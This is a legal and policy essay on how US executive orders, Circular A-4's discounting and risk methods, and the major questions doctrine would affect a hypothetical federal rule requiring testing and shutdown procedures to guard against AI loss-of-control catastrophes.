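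The better criticism is that a threshold alone does not show that a rule is justified. Clinton's order calls for a determination that the benefits justify the costs, so an agency must also explain why it expects the rule to meet the threshold. It could do this without a precise probability. For the example rule, it might argue from the 2026 break-ins and expert testimony that the risk is probably above 1 in 5,000, and from tests of shutdown procedures that the rule would remove at least half of it. That would be enough, since the rule would have to remove only about 38% of a 1 in 5,000 risk to break even. Developers could dispute both claims, but a court would have some reasoning to review.

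### Ten repeals for each new rule

As of December 2026, agencies must also meet requirements that count only costs. President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, in January 2025. It requires an agency that proposes a new rule to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal and to offset the new rule's costs with the savings from those repeals. Since fiscal year 2026, OMB has also set an annual limit on the net cost of each agency's new rules and repeals.

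*Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), by OIRA's acting head, lets agencies count guidance documents and paperwork requirements toward the ten repeals, so the number of repeals may be easier to meet than the savings. The example rule would generally need about $1 billion a year in savings elsewhere. A cabinet department counts as a single agency, so it could look for those savings across all its bureaus. A new AI agency would have no old rules to repeal and would have to ask OMB to let it use another agency's savings.

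Clark also wrote that the new order has "no effect on the consideration of benefits" and that Clinton's order remains the main one. Fraas and his co-authors disagree and argue that the ten-for-one requirement "effectively replaces" the benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs and savings. Clark is formally right, because a new rule still has to pass the benefit-cost test, but Fraas and his co-authors are right about the practical effect. The agency has to find the same $1 billion of savings whether the rule has benefits of $13 billion a year or $13 million.

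Trump exempted national security rules, but Clark's guidance makes the exemption very narrow. The agency's analysis must show that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For an ordinary binding rule, OIRA must also agree that the agency has "good cause" to skip notice and comment, for instance because a comment period would be impracticable. The example rule would probably not qualify if the agency had time to take comments on it. The emergency exemption usually only postpones the repeals and savings. The President's chief of staff can also request an exemption, which the order requires OMB to grant, so the rule would have a much better chance with White House support.

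Unless a law requires otherwise, an agency also needs written approval from OMB to issue a rule that is missing from the latest edition of the Unified Agenda, the government's published list of planned rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) reported that by mid-2026 the administration had published no edition since the one for spring 2025. An agency that thought of the example rule after that edition would have needed OMB's permission.

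### The October 2025 memo on repeals

OIRA reviews repeals much faster. In October 2025 Clark issued OMB's memo *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, which normally limits OIRA's review to 28 days for repeals that rest on factual evidence and 14 days for repeals of "facially unlawful" rules. He told agencies to repeal the unlawful rules without notice and comment, including those that violate the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim power of vast economic or political significance. If an agency based the example rule on an old, general statute, a later administration could call the rule unlawful on this ground and try to repeal it within weeks.

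Lewis, in *The Trump Administration's Latest Strategy to Rush Deregulation*, argues that such repeals would be vulnerable in court. The D.C. Circuit has rejected the idea that agencies can skip notice and comment when the earlier rule was defective. Another agency skipped it because it believed the statute required its new rule, and a federal judge in Texas refused to excuse the omission.

Clark's advice on evidence-based repeals is more troubling for rare risks. He wrote that agencies always regulate under uncertainty, and can make a powerful case for repeal when experience shows that a rule's costs exceed its benefits. This is sensible for seatbelt rules, but experience with the example rule would almost certainly show costs and no catastrophe, whether or not the rule was working. Lewis makes a similar point about another suggestion in the memo, that few violations may mean a rule is unnecessary.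 He quotes Justice Ginsburg, who compared dropping a protection that works to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.

The break-even formula also works for repeals. Repealing the example rule would save $1 billion a year, so with the same values it would be worthwhile only if it raised the annual risk by less than 1 in 13,000. Clark urged agencies to use numbers where they can, but also to give weight to benefits of repeal that they can only describe, such as greater private freedom. An agency that counted those benefits while ignoring an unquantified risk of catastrophe would be open to Lewis's objection that its reasoning was inconsistent. Fraas and his co-authors report that in January 2026 the EPA declined to put a dollar value on the health benefits of limiting emissions from gas turbines, citing uncertainty in the estimates. If an AI agency did the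 same, its analysis would compare a dollar figure for a rule's costs with only a written description of its benefits.

### Independent agencies and Trump v. Slaughter

Until 2025, Congress could have kept an AI rule away from OIRA by assigning it to an independent commission, because Clinton's Executive Order 12866 exempted those commissions from review. In February 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14215 ended the exemption for everything except the Federal Reserve's monetary policy (Federal Register, 2025). The NRC, for example, must now send its rules and guidance to OIRA, which decides whether they are significant, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Executive Order 14215 also makes the President's and the Attorney General's legal opinions binding on all executive branch employees, so a commission would need permission to defend a reading of an AI statute in court that contradicts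 theirs.

The Supreme Court then made it easier for the President to enforce such orders. On June 29, 2026, it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not limit the President's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected them from dismissal without cause. The decision directly concerns only that commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will. In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors, citing the central bank's distinct history.

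A commissioner who ignored OIRA's objections to the example rule would therefore risk being fired, although nobody could sue over the breach of the order. A President worried about loss of control could also dismiss commissioners who refused to regulate it. Congress could still make a rule harder to adopt or repeal by requiring a supermajority vote on a commission. It could also order an agency to issue the rule by a fixed date. Clark's guidance lets an agency facing an imminent statutory deadline issue the rule first and find the repeals and savings afterwards.

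## The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 and its withdrawal

Agencies prepare their cost-benefit analyses for OIRA under Circular A-4, a set of instructions from OMB, the White House budget office. The circular covers questions that statutes rarely address, such as how much less a harm counts if it is 50 years away, and whether a small chance of ruin is worse than a certain loss of the same expected size. OMB wrote the first version in 2003. In 2023, under President Biden, it issued a revision that made rules against rare catastrophes easier to justify. In early 2025, under President Trump, it restored the 2003 version.

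### A footnote on catastrophes

OMB published a draft of the revision in April 2023 and the final version in November. Neither has a section on catastrophic risk. The most direct guidance in the draft, OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), is a footnote to a passage about how many years an analysis should cover. Under the footnote, when a rule could prevent a catastrophe "with some probability", an agency may count the long-run effects on others, including future generations, as well as the effects on the people hit immediately.

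The footnote permits this but does not require it. It also leaves open whether people who would never be born count as "affected by the catastrophic event", and the answer would decide most of the value of preventing human extinction. The draft touches on the subject in two other places. One gives the chance of a catastrophe as a reason to discount the distant future, presumably because future people may not exist. The other mentions pandemic preparedness as an investment that could reduce risk.

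GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) reviewed both versions section by section and reported no new guidance on catastrophes in the final one. The changes that matter for rare disasters are in the general instructions.

| | 2003 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3% and 7% | 2% |
| Effects on later generations | Same rates, with a lower one as an optional extra | Rate falls gradually from 2% to 1.1% |
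| People abroad | Report separately | May go in the main estimate in some cases |
| Attitude to risk | Assume neutrality, or explain why not | Count aversion to risk where it matters |
| Benefits with no dollar value | Describe them and consider a break-even analysis | Much the same |
| Rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more | Formal analysis of uncertainty | Much the same |

### How much the future counts

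Discounting converts a future cost or benefit into its value today. At a rate of *r*, a cost or benefit *t* years away keeps 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of its value. A harm 50 years away keeps about 3% of its value at a rate of 7%, 23% at 3% and 37% at 2%. A harm 100 years away keeps about 0.1%, 5% and 14% at the same rates.

The 2003 text asks agencies to report their results at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate was roughly what savers had earned on long-term government debt after inflation. The 7% rate was the average pre-tax return on private investment, which a rule might displace. By 2023 the long-run return on government debt had fallen, and OMB's method gave 1.7% in the draft. OMB raised this to 2.0% in the final version after switching to another measure of inflation. OMB's *Current and Historical Estimates of the Social Rate of Time Preference* (2023) shows that OMB meant to update the figure every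 three years. Bergeson and Hutton (2023) report in *OIRA Issues Final Revisions to Circular A-4 to Improve Regulatory Analysis* that OMB also dropped the 7% rate and let the 2% rate decline after 2079.

Agencies still had to allow for displaced investment. The draft's default method was to multiply any costs or benefits that fell on investment by up to 1.2. For distant harms, this correction matters much less than a higher discount rate. It raises a rule's costs by at most a fifth, while a higher rate can cut the weight of a benefit 50 years away from 37% to 3%.

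The declining rate rests on an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman. Nobody knows what interest rates will be over the next century, but suppose that 1% and 7% are equally likely. A harm 100 years away would keep 37% of its weight at 1% and about 0.1% at 7%, for an average of about 18.5%. A constant rate of 1.7%, well below the 4% average of the two rates, gives the same weight. At longer horizons, the lower rate accounts for more of the average weight, so the equivalent constant rate falls.

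The discount rate does not affect whether the example rule breaks even. Its costs and benefits arrive together every year, so discounting shrinks both equally, and the break-even reduction in annual probability stays at 1 in 13,000. The rate does matter if the agency also counts lasting damage, as the draft's footnote allowed. If the catastrophe also reduced national output by $1 trillion a year forever, that loss would be worth about $14 trillion at the time of the catastrophe at a 7% rate, $33 trillion at 3% and $50 trillion at 2%. With $13 trillion added for the million deaths, the rule would break even if it reduced the annual probability by about 1 in 27,000 at 7%, or 1 in 63,000 at 2%.

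One reason for discounting is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. After a catastrophe they might be poorer. The draft included a formula, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, that shows what follows:

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*

Here *ρ* is people's preference for having things sooner, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. OMB used 1.4 for *η* elsewhere in the draft. If *ρ* is 0.5% and consumption grows by 1.5% a year, the discount rate is 2.6%. If consumption instead shrinks by 1% a year, the rate is −0.9%, so a dollar lost in the future counts for more than a dollar lost today. OMB left the formula out of the final version.

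### Paying extra to avoid ruin

The 2003 text tells agencies to assume risk neutrality unless they explain why not. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average outcome, and treats a 1% chance of losing $30,000 as being as bad as a certain loss of $300. Most people would pay more than $300 to avoid that risk, which is why they buy insurance. In 2023 OMB dropped the presumption and recommended using certainty equivalents, where the certainty equivalent of a gamble is the fixed sum that the person facing it would consider just as good.

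The final version gave the mathematics in more detail and again used the figure of 1.4. Under the standard formula, someone who lives on $60,000 a year and faces a 1% chance of losing half of it would pay about $480 to remove the risk, or 1.6 times the expected loss. For a 1% chance of losing 90%, the person would pay about $2,200, or four times the expected loss. The multiple grows with the severity of the loss, so using certainty equivalents favours rules that prevent disasters over rules that prevent the same expected damage from smaller losses.

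In the example rule, the $13 million value of a statistical life already reflects what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death, so adding a premium for that risk could double-count their aversion to it. The agency would have a better case for applying a premium to the survivors' losses. The agency would also struggle to measure how averse people are to this particular disaster. OMB acknowledged in the draft that it is difficult to estimate what people would pay to avoid risks that are unprecedented or that fall mainly on others, such as future generations.

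The formula also stops giving useful results when the possible loss is extreme. As the loss approaches everything a person has, the amount they would pay to avoid the risk approaches their whole income, however small the probability. An agency that uses the formula for a catastrophe has to decide how bad the worst outcome can be, and that decision may determine the result.

### People abroad, and a risk that grows

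Under the 2003 text, agencies should focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report other effects separately. The 2023 version let them include effects on people abroad in the main estimate in certain cases, for example when doing so would encourage other governments to regulate too, or when those effects served as a proxy for American interests such as national security. An agency that counted benefits to foreigners generally had to count costs to them as well, and show the effects on Americans separately if it could.

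For loss of control, this could matter more than the discount rate, because an AI system that escaped in the United States could do harm anywhere. If the catastrophe killed the same share of people worldwide, it would kill about 24 million instead of one million. With each death valued at $13 million, the rule would break even if it reduced the annual probability of the catastrophe by about 1 in 310,000. Many analysts would use a lower value in poorer countries, because people there can't afford to pay as much for safety. Critics find that offensive, but a single worldwide value would assume people in poor countries would pay far more than they can.

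The draft also told agencies to account for harms likely to become more severe without the rule. This guidance fits AI because METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because of their limited capabilities. An agency could argue that, without the rule, the risk will rise as the models become more capable. It would need evidence for that trend, and developers could respond that safeguards will improve too.

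### Objections from reviewers and critics

OMB sent the draft to eight peer reviewers and asked them about six topics, including the discount rate, effects abroad, unquantified effects and uncertainty (OMB, 2023). It also received almost 4,500 public comments, of which only 185 were unique and substantive, according to a count cited in Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*.

Several reviewers objected to relying on a single discount rate. Blomquist (2024), in *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4*, records that he and fellow reviewers Aldy and Coglianese all questioned it. Another reviewer, the economist Kip Viscusi, wanted agencies to report results at several rates. He also warned that citing OMB's guidance may not be enough to defend an agency's choice of rate in court. That seems right, since State Farm requires agencies to give their own reasons. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is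 Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, praised the draft's case for a lower rate but questioned starting as low as 1.7%. The final version raised the rate slightly but kept a single default.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, made the most basic objection. Its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* argued that the weight owed to the future is an ethical question, and that taking a discount rate from bond markets makes it look scientific. CEI thought the old 3% rate was just as arbitrary. The objection goes too far for effects over the next 20 or 30 years, because bond yields do show what people accept in return for waiting. It is more persuasive for distant effects. OMB itself wrote in the draft that no comparable market rates exist for very long periods, and that future citizens cannot take part in decisions that affect them.

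Supporters welcomed the features that made the revision useful for analysing rare disasters. Equitable Growth's *Circular A–4 Comment Letter* (2023), from a think tank that studies inequality, endorsed certainty equivalents because they account for the benefit of avoiding downside risks. It also supported counting effects across borders when a problem is global.

### Deep uncertainty and the precautionary principle

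Neither version settles whether cost-benefit analysis can handle a risk like this. The method multiplies each outcome by its probability, but under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or cannot give any. Averaging their guesses hides the disagreement, and the weighted average of 1 in 10,000 in the example rule may be a probability that no expert in the dispute believes.

The best-known alternative is the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This would let an agency act on the evidence about loss of control, but it does not determine how much to spend. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, as Congress did for pesticides but not for workplace chemicals.

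The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, has been a leading critic of the strong versions of the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that they forbid every option, because regulation creates risks too. For instance, a rule that slowed AI development might delay medical discoveries, so a consistent believer in precaution would have to oppose both the rule and the technology.

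Sunstein nevertheless defends a narrower principle for catastrophes. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argues that regulators should take account of the full expected harm even when a disaster is very unlikely, and may pay something extra as insurance against it. When nobody can assign probabilities, he thinks it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin, but only if the worst outcome is grave and removing it does not cost too much.

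Applying maximin strictly would mean rejecting the example rule. Testing and shutdown procedures would make a catastrophe less likely, but one could still happen. The worst outcome is therefore a million deaths with or without the rule, and the rule adds $1 billion a year in costs. Maximin supports only measures that rule out the disaster altogether, such as a complete ban on the most dangerous systems, which would cost far more.

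A test called minimax regret suits partial measures better. The agency asks how much it would lose if each choice proved wrong, and picks the one with the smaller maximum loss. If it adopts the rule and the low estimate is right, it wastes nearly $1 billion a year. If it rejects the rule and the high estimate is right, it forgoes $13 billion a year times the share of the risk the rule would have removed, minus the $1 billion saved. Wrongly rejecting the rule therefore loses more if the rule would remove more than about 15% of the risk. The agency can apply this test without deciding which experts to believe, but it must still decide whose estimates to include in the range. Developers could defeat the argument for the rule by getting the highest estimate excluded, and advocates could strengthen it by finding an expert with a higher one.

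### Weitzman's argument about extremes

In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, Weitzman raised a different problem for cost-benefit analysis. He argued that extreme outcomes can account for most of the expected loss, even though analysts usually concentrate on the likely outcomes and treat the extremes as a minor correction.

Whether they do depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get larger. Suppose that a disaster that kills 1,000 people has an annual chance of 1 in 100, and that each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster five times less likely. Disasters that kill 1,000 people would then cause an expected ten deaths a year, and disasters that kill a million would cause 80, even though they happen only once in 12,500 years on average. If each tenfold increase instead made a disaster 20 times less likely, the million-death disasters would cause only about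 one expected death a year. Statisticians call the first pattern a fat tail. An analyst often cannot tell which pattern is correct, because past data are scarcest for the rarest events.

Weitzman showed that fat tails, combined with the kind of aversion to ruin that certainty equivalents measure, could leave the expected loss with no upper limit. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this result needs special assumptions, including that people would pay without limit to avoid a vanishingly small chance of ruin, which they would not. The number of American deaths is also capped by the population of 340 million. Even if the expected loss is finite, an analysis that omits the extreme cases may miss most of the risk.

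The example rule shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that, besides the risk of the smaller catastrophe, there is a 1 in 10 million chance each year that loss of control kills every American. At $13 million each, 340 million deaths amount to about $4.4 quadrillion, so removing this extra risk would be worth about $440 million a year, compared with $13 million a year for the low estimate of the main risk. That is about $1.30 a year for each American, so the huge total does not depend on people paying more than they have.

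Even so, the addition would not justify the rule at the low estimate, because the two benefits together come to less than half of the $1 billion cost. At the high estimate it would hardly matter, since the benefit from addressing the main risk is already $13 billion a year. It could decide the case for estimates in between. However, its value is extremely sensitive to the probability of extinction, which nobody can check. Removing a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction is worth $4.4 billion a year, while removing a 1 in 100 million chance is worth $44 million a year.

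Opponents would also say that anyone can justify almost anything by citing a tiny probability of extinction. Developers could claim a 1 in 10 million chance that the rule itself would cause extinction, by leaving the country without an AI system it needed to stop a pandemic. The agency could reasonably ignore either number unless someone explained how that disaster would happen and why its probability is not a hundred times smaller.

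Phillips-Robins's 2022 paper on catastrophic risk takes a middle position: agencies should quantify what they can and give qualitative reasons as well. For the example rule, the agency could publish its break-even figures beside the expert estimates and explain which estimates it found more credible and why. Readers could then see how much of the decision rested on calculation and how much on judgement.

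Combining numbers with a qualitative explanation seems better than using either alone. An agency that gave only numbers would be tempted to present a guess as a measurement, and one that gave only words would hide whether it was prepared to spend $1 billion or $100 billion a year. But officials can use qualitative reasons to reach whatever result they wanted, and courts would rarely stop them, because State Farm requires only a rational explanation.

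### The return to the 2003 text

According to OMB's *Regulatory Matters*, a list of its guidance, the 2023 version took effect on March 1, 2024 for proposed rules and on January 1, 2025 for most final rules. Executive Order 14192, the ten-for-one order that President Trump signed on January 31, 2025, also directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. Some sources, including Robinson, date the withdrawal to January and others to February, probably because some use the date of the order and others use the date when OMB carried it out.

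OMB at first left in place the 2023 version of Circular A-94, a companion document on the analysis of federal spending. Robinson found this odd because the two circulars were so similar. In April 2025, OMB's director removed the inconsistency by reinstating the 1992 version of A-94, which uses a standard discount rate of 7% (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

The 2003 text still lets an agency do most of what the 2023 version encouraged. The agency can try a lower discount rate when a rule has important effects on later generations, as long as it also reports results at 3% and 7%. It can report deaths abroad separately, and it can depart from risk neutrality if it explains why. Where it cannot put a dollar value on a benefit, it can describe the benefit and use break-even analysis. If the science is too uncertain to support probabilities, the agency can present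 several scenarios without them.

The main loss from withdrawing the 2023 revision is that its methods are no longer the default. In 2024 an agency could use a 2% discount rate and account for risk aversion because OMB recommended both. Now it has to justify each as a departure from the standard method, and OIRA officials who dislike the rule can insist on that method. Under either version, a court would ask whether the agency's choices were reasonable, because OMB guidance does not bind courts.

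The 2003 text also suggests that an agency short of data consider postponing its decision to do more research, while weighing the costs of delay. This is good advice for regulating many chemicals, but it suits the example rule less well because a catastrophe during the delay would be irreversible. The agency could instead start with the testing and reporting requirements and decide later whether to require shutdown procedures.

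## The major questions doctrine

A court can strike down a rule that the White House has approved if Congress never gave the agency the power to issue it. This is most likely when an agency bases an ambitious new rule on an old, general statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress, and a plausible reading of a broad phrase is not enough. Even if the agency behind the example rule proved that the high estimate of the risk is right and that the rule is worth $13 billion a year, a court could still strike the rule down for lack of clear authorization.

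### From cigarettes to power plants

The leading early case is *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority to regulate cigarettes. Its statute covered drugs, defined to include almost any product other than food that is meant to change how the body works, and nicotine seems to fit that definition. Five justices nevertheless ruled against the agency. The FDA had said for decades that it had no power over tobacco, and Congress had passed several tobacco laws in the meantime without giving it any. The majority did not believe that Congress had delegated so important a decision "in so cryptic a fashion". Congress gave the FDA express power over tobacco in 2009.

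The justices later used similar reasoning against an Attorney General who tried to stop doctors from prescribing drugs for assisted suicide, against EPA permit requirements for millions of small sources of greenhouse gases, and against a national ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. But no majority opinion used the name "major questions doctrine" until 2022. E&E News' *Supreme Court climate ruling may chill regulation* quotes the lawyer Jonathan Berry, who had filed a brief asking for a stronger doctrine, as writing that the Court had "finally given full voice" to something long implicit.

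### West Virginia v. EPA

The Supreme Court decided *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* in 2022. Section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act, which dates from 1970, lets the EPA limit certain pollution from existing power plants. The agency bases the limit on the "best system of emission reduction" that it finds adequately demonstrated, considering cost and other factors. Until 2015, it had always chosen measures that made individual plants run more cleanly.

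Only one of the three measures in the Clean Power Plan of 2015 was to burn coal more efficiently. The other two moved electricity generation from coal to natural gas, and from both to wind and solar. The EPA set limits that no existing coal plant could meet by improving its equipment, so owners would have to run their plants less, invest in cleaner generation or buy emission allowances. The EPA projected that coal's share of the country's electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. The government expected the plan to impose billions of dollars in compliance costs, close dozens of coal plants and eliminate tens of thousands of jobs.

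The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016, and in 2019, under a new president, the EPA repealed it, arguing that it lacked this power under the major questions doctrine. The D.C. Circuit rejected the repeal, but in 2022 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the EPA had lacked the authority to adopt the plan.

Chief Justice Roberts relied on several signs that the case raised a major question:

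- **Economic and political weight.** The EPA would be deciding how Americans get their energy. On its reading, it could have gone further and forced coal plants to stop generating altogether.
- **An old statute put to new use.** The agency had found a power that nobody had noticed before in the vague words of a gap-filling provision it had rarely used.
- **Inaction by Congress.** Congress had repeatedly rejected bills for carbon trading, which the plan in effect adopted, and had also declined to enact a carbon tax.
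- **Lack of expertise.** In a budget request, the EPA had itself told Congress that understanding trends in electricity transmission and storage required skills its rules had not traditionally needed.

Having decided that the case raised a major question, Roberts required "clear congressional authorization" and found none. He called the word "system", taken out of context, "an empty vessel". The government pointed out that Congress had used similar words for emissions trading elsewhere in the Act, but Roberts replied that this did not make trading the kind of system Congress meant in Section 111. He did not decide whether the EPA could ever go beyond measures at individual plants.

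Roberts also did not say how many signs make a question major, or how to weigh them. The Congressional Research Service (2022) noted that the opinion described the doctrine in more detail than earlier cases had. But *West Virginia v. EPA*, an essay published by the Cato Institute, criticizes Roberts for analyzing the statute too little, asking first whether the question was major, and giving lower courts little guidance. The criticism seems fair. A judge can tell from the opinion that restructuring the electricity industry is a major question, but not whether a smaller change would be.

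### Justice Kagan's dissent

Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, thought Congress had deliberately chosen the broad words "best system" so that the EPA could respond to new problems with new methods. She considered cutting pollution from power plants the agency's ordinary work, and shifting generation a cheap and familiar way to do it. She objected that the majority had replaced the usual practice of reading words in context with a "tougher-to-satisfy set of rules" (quoted in a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2022). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kagan Throws Down the Gauntlet* interpreted the dissent as a challenge to the majority's claim to be textualists, judges who decide cases by the words Congress enacted.

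Kagan also gave a practical reason for broad delegation. Members of Congress often know that they do not know enough to regulate a subject sensibly, and they cannot anticipate how circumstances will change, so they give general powers to agencies that employ experts.

Kagan pointed out that the power industry had met the plan's national emissions target without the plan, because market forces had moved generation away from coal. This makes the plan look less transformative than the majority thought, but Roberts's reasoning does not depend on the size of the shift. He distinguished a pollution rule that happens to reduce coal's market share from a rule that sets that share. He also doubted that an agency may use any method that serves its goal. He noted that burning less coal would reduce injuries from coal dust, but that nobody thinks OSHA may order power plants to burn less.

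### "Grave danger" and the vaccine-or-test rule

Five months before *West Virginia*, the Supreme Court blocked an OSHA rule in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022) (*NFIB*). The case matters for catastrophic risk because Congress had expressly given OSHA emergency authority. The workplace safety statute requires OSHA to issue an emergency standard, effective immediately and without notice and comment, if employees face "grave danger" from harmful substances or agents "or from new hazards" and the standard is necessary to protect them.

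In November 2021 OSHA used this power against COVID-19, requiring employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that each worker either was vaccinated or wore a mask and took a weekly test. The rule covered about 84 million workers. OSHA estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives in six months, or about one for every 13,000 workers. The virus had already killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, so the danger was known and measurable.

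The Court blocked the rule by six votes to three. In an unsigned opinion, the majority held that OSHA may set "workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures". Because people also catch COVID-19 at home, in schools and at sporting events, the majority compared it to everyday dangers such as crime and air pollution. It also gave weight to the fact that OSHA had never adopted a broad public health rule in its half century. It accepted that the agency could regulate workplaces where the job itself created a special danger, such as laboratories that handle the virus or unusually cramped sites.

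The three dissenters answered that nothing in the text limits OSHA to hazards that exist only at work. OSHA regulates fire risks and poor sanitation, which people also encounter elsewhere. Employees have little control over whom they share a room with for eight hours a day, so the agency has good reason to act even against a danger found everywhere. The dissenters have the better reading of "new hazards". The majority's best point is that an agency that could regulate any danger workers share with everyone else could regulate most of American life.

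On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the justices voted 5–4 to allow a vaccine requirement for workers at health facilities that take federal money. The statute in that case did not mention vaccination either. It gave the health department a general power to set conditions for patients' health and safety, and the majority thought this power plainly covered stopping staff from infecting patients.

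The two decisions suggest that whether a rule fits the agency's usual subject can matter more than how grave the danger is. OSHA would therefore be a poor choice to issue the example rule. An escaped AI model that killed a million Americans would endanger the developer's staff about as much as everyone else, so a court could say that the rule protects the public rather than the workplace.

### Student loans and the babysitter

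In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court ruled 6–3 against a plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt. A 2003 law let the Education Secretary "waive or modify" the rules on student aid during a national emergency. The majority rejected the government's argument that an emergency law should be read broadly because its purpose is to deal with the unforeseen.

Justice Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately to explain why she considers the doctrine legitimate. Some lawyers understand it as a clear-statement rule, under which a judge must reject even the best reading of a statute if Congress did not speak plainly enough. Barrett thinks such rules are hard to reconcile with textualism. She instead treats the doctrine as an ordinary part of reading a statute in context.

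Barrett's example is a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel, she has followed the instructions literally, but most people would say she exceeded them. The answer could change if the parent had left park tickets on the counter or shown the babysitter where the suitcases were. Barrett argues that a reasonable reader similarly expects Congress to make the largest policy decisions itself, but other evidence can show that it delegated one to an agency.

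Unlike a judge who applies a clear-statement rule, a judge who follows Barrett could uphold a major regulation based on general statutory language if the surrounding evidence was strong enough.

### The 2026 tariff decision

The Supreme Court justices discussed this disagreement at length in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 20, 2026). President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property to deal with an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat.

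Six justices held that the Act allows no tariffs. It never mentions tariffs or duties, and the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. Only three of the six, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. They noted that no president had used the Act for tariffs in almost 50 years. To show the scale of the power, they cited the government's own claims that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support trade deals worth $15 trillion.

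The same three justices refused to make an exception for emergencies. Roberts cited the student loan case and warned that emergency powers tend to produce emergencies. They also refused an exception for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the peacetime power to tax imports. "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine," Roberts wrote. In his view, a statute does not delegate every major power just because it deals with major problems.

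Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result without the doctrine. The Act's nine verbs and 11 kinds of transaction combine into 99 permitted actions, and apart from the disputed one, none of them raises revenue. Congress had also put a cap, a time limit or demanding procedures on every tariff power it had explicitly granted. She counted "common sense" about how Congress usually delegates as one of her ordinary tools of interpretation.

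Gorsuch answered that this was the doctrine under another name. He wrote that in four earlier cases the dissenters had read broad words in emergency or environmental laws as broadly as they could, but now read equally broad words narrowly. Kagan replied that she had used the same method each time and that it will not always favour or always disfavour the executive. Gorsuch defended an openly demanding rule, which he traced to a 1786 English decision that stopped a cutlers' company from seizing poorly made forks without express power from Parliament. He denied that Congress must use particular words. "Tariff", "duty" or "tax on imported goods" would have been enough, but "regulate" was too general.

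Barrett thought Gorsuch was proposing something new. If the Constitution allows Congress to give the president a power, she asked, "who are we to get in the way?" She agreed with him about this statute because all the contextual clues pointed against tariffs.

**Kavanaugh**, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, accepted the doctrine but thought the Act satisfied it. President Nixon had defended a 10% tariff in 1971 under the same words in an earlier law, and in 1976 the Supreme Court had upheld President Ford's fees on imported oil under similar wording. Kavanaugh found it odd that a president could block all Chinese imports but not charge a $1 tariff on them. He would also exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine, because Congress often deliberately gives presidents wide discretion there.

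### What lower courts have to work with

Six members of the Court support the major questions doctrine for domestic regulation: the three justices who applied it in the tariff case and the three dissenters, who also endorsed it. West Virginia also remains a binding majority decision. A judge reviewing an AI safety rule therefore could not treat the doctrine as weakened.

The refusal of an emergency exception also has more support than its three votes, because the majority in the student loan case had already rejected much the same argument. Whether there is an exception for foreign affairs is unsettled. Three justices rejected one for tariffs, three would adopt one, and the other three did not need to decide. Even Gorsuch accepts that the doctrine may have less force where the Constitution gives the president and Congress shared power, which could matter for export controls on AI models.

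Judges still have not agreed on how clear a statute must be. The most useful guide may be a list of four factors in Kavanaugh's dissent, since Gorsuch called it largely what he would have written and Barrett had considered the same factors in 2023. The factors are whether the agency is drawing a new power from an old statute, how it has read that statute in the past, whether the action fits its mission and expertise, and whether the statutory language is oblique. But when Kavanaugh and Gorsuch applied the list to the same tariffs, Kavanaugh thought all four factors favoured the president, while Gorsuch counted three against him. Gorsuch also warned that the list is not complete.

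### An agency that disclaims its own power

An agency can invoke the doctrine to justify repealing its own rules, as the EPA did with the Clean Power Plan in 2019. The EPA did so again, on a larger scale, in February 2026, when it repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. It also repealed the emission standards for new vehicles that the Clean Air Act had required it to set because of that finding.

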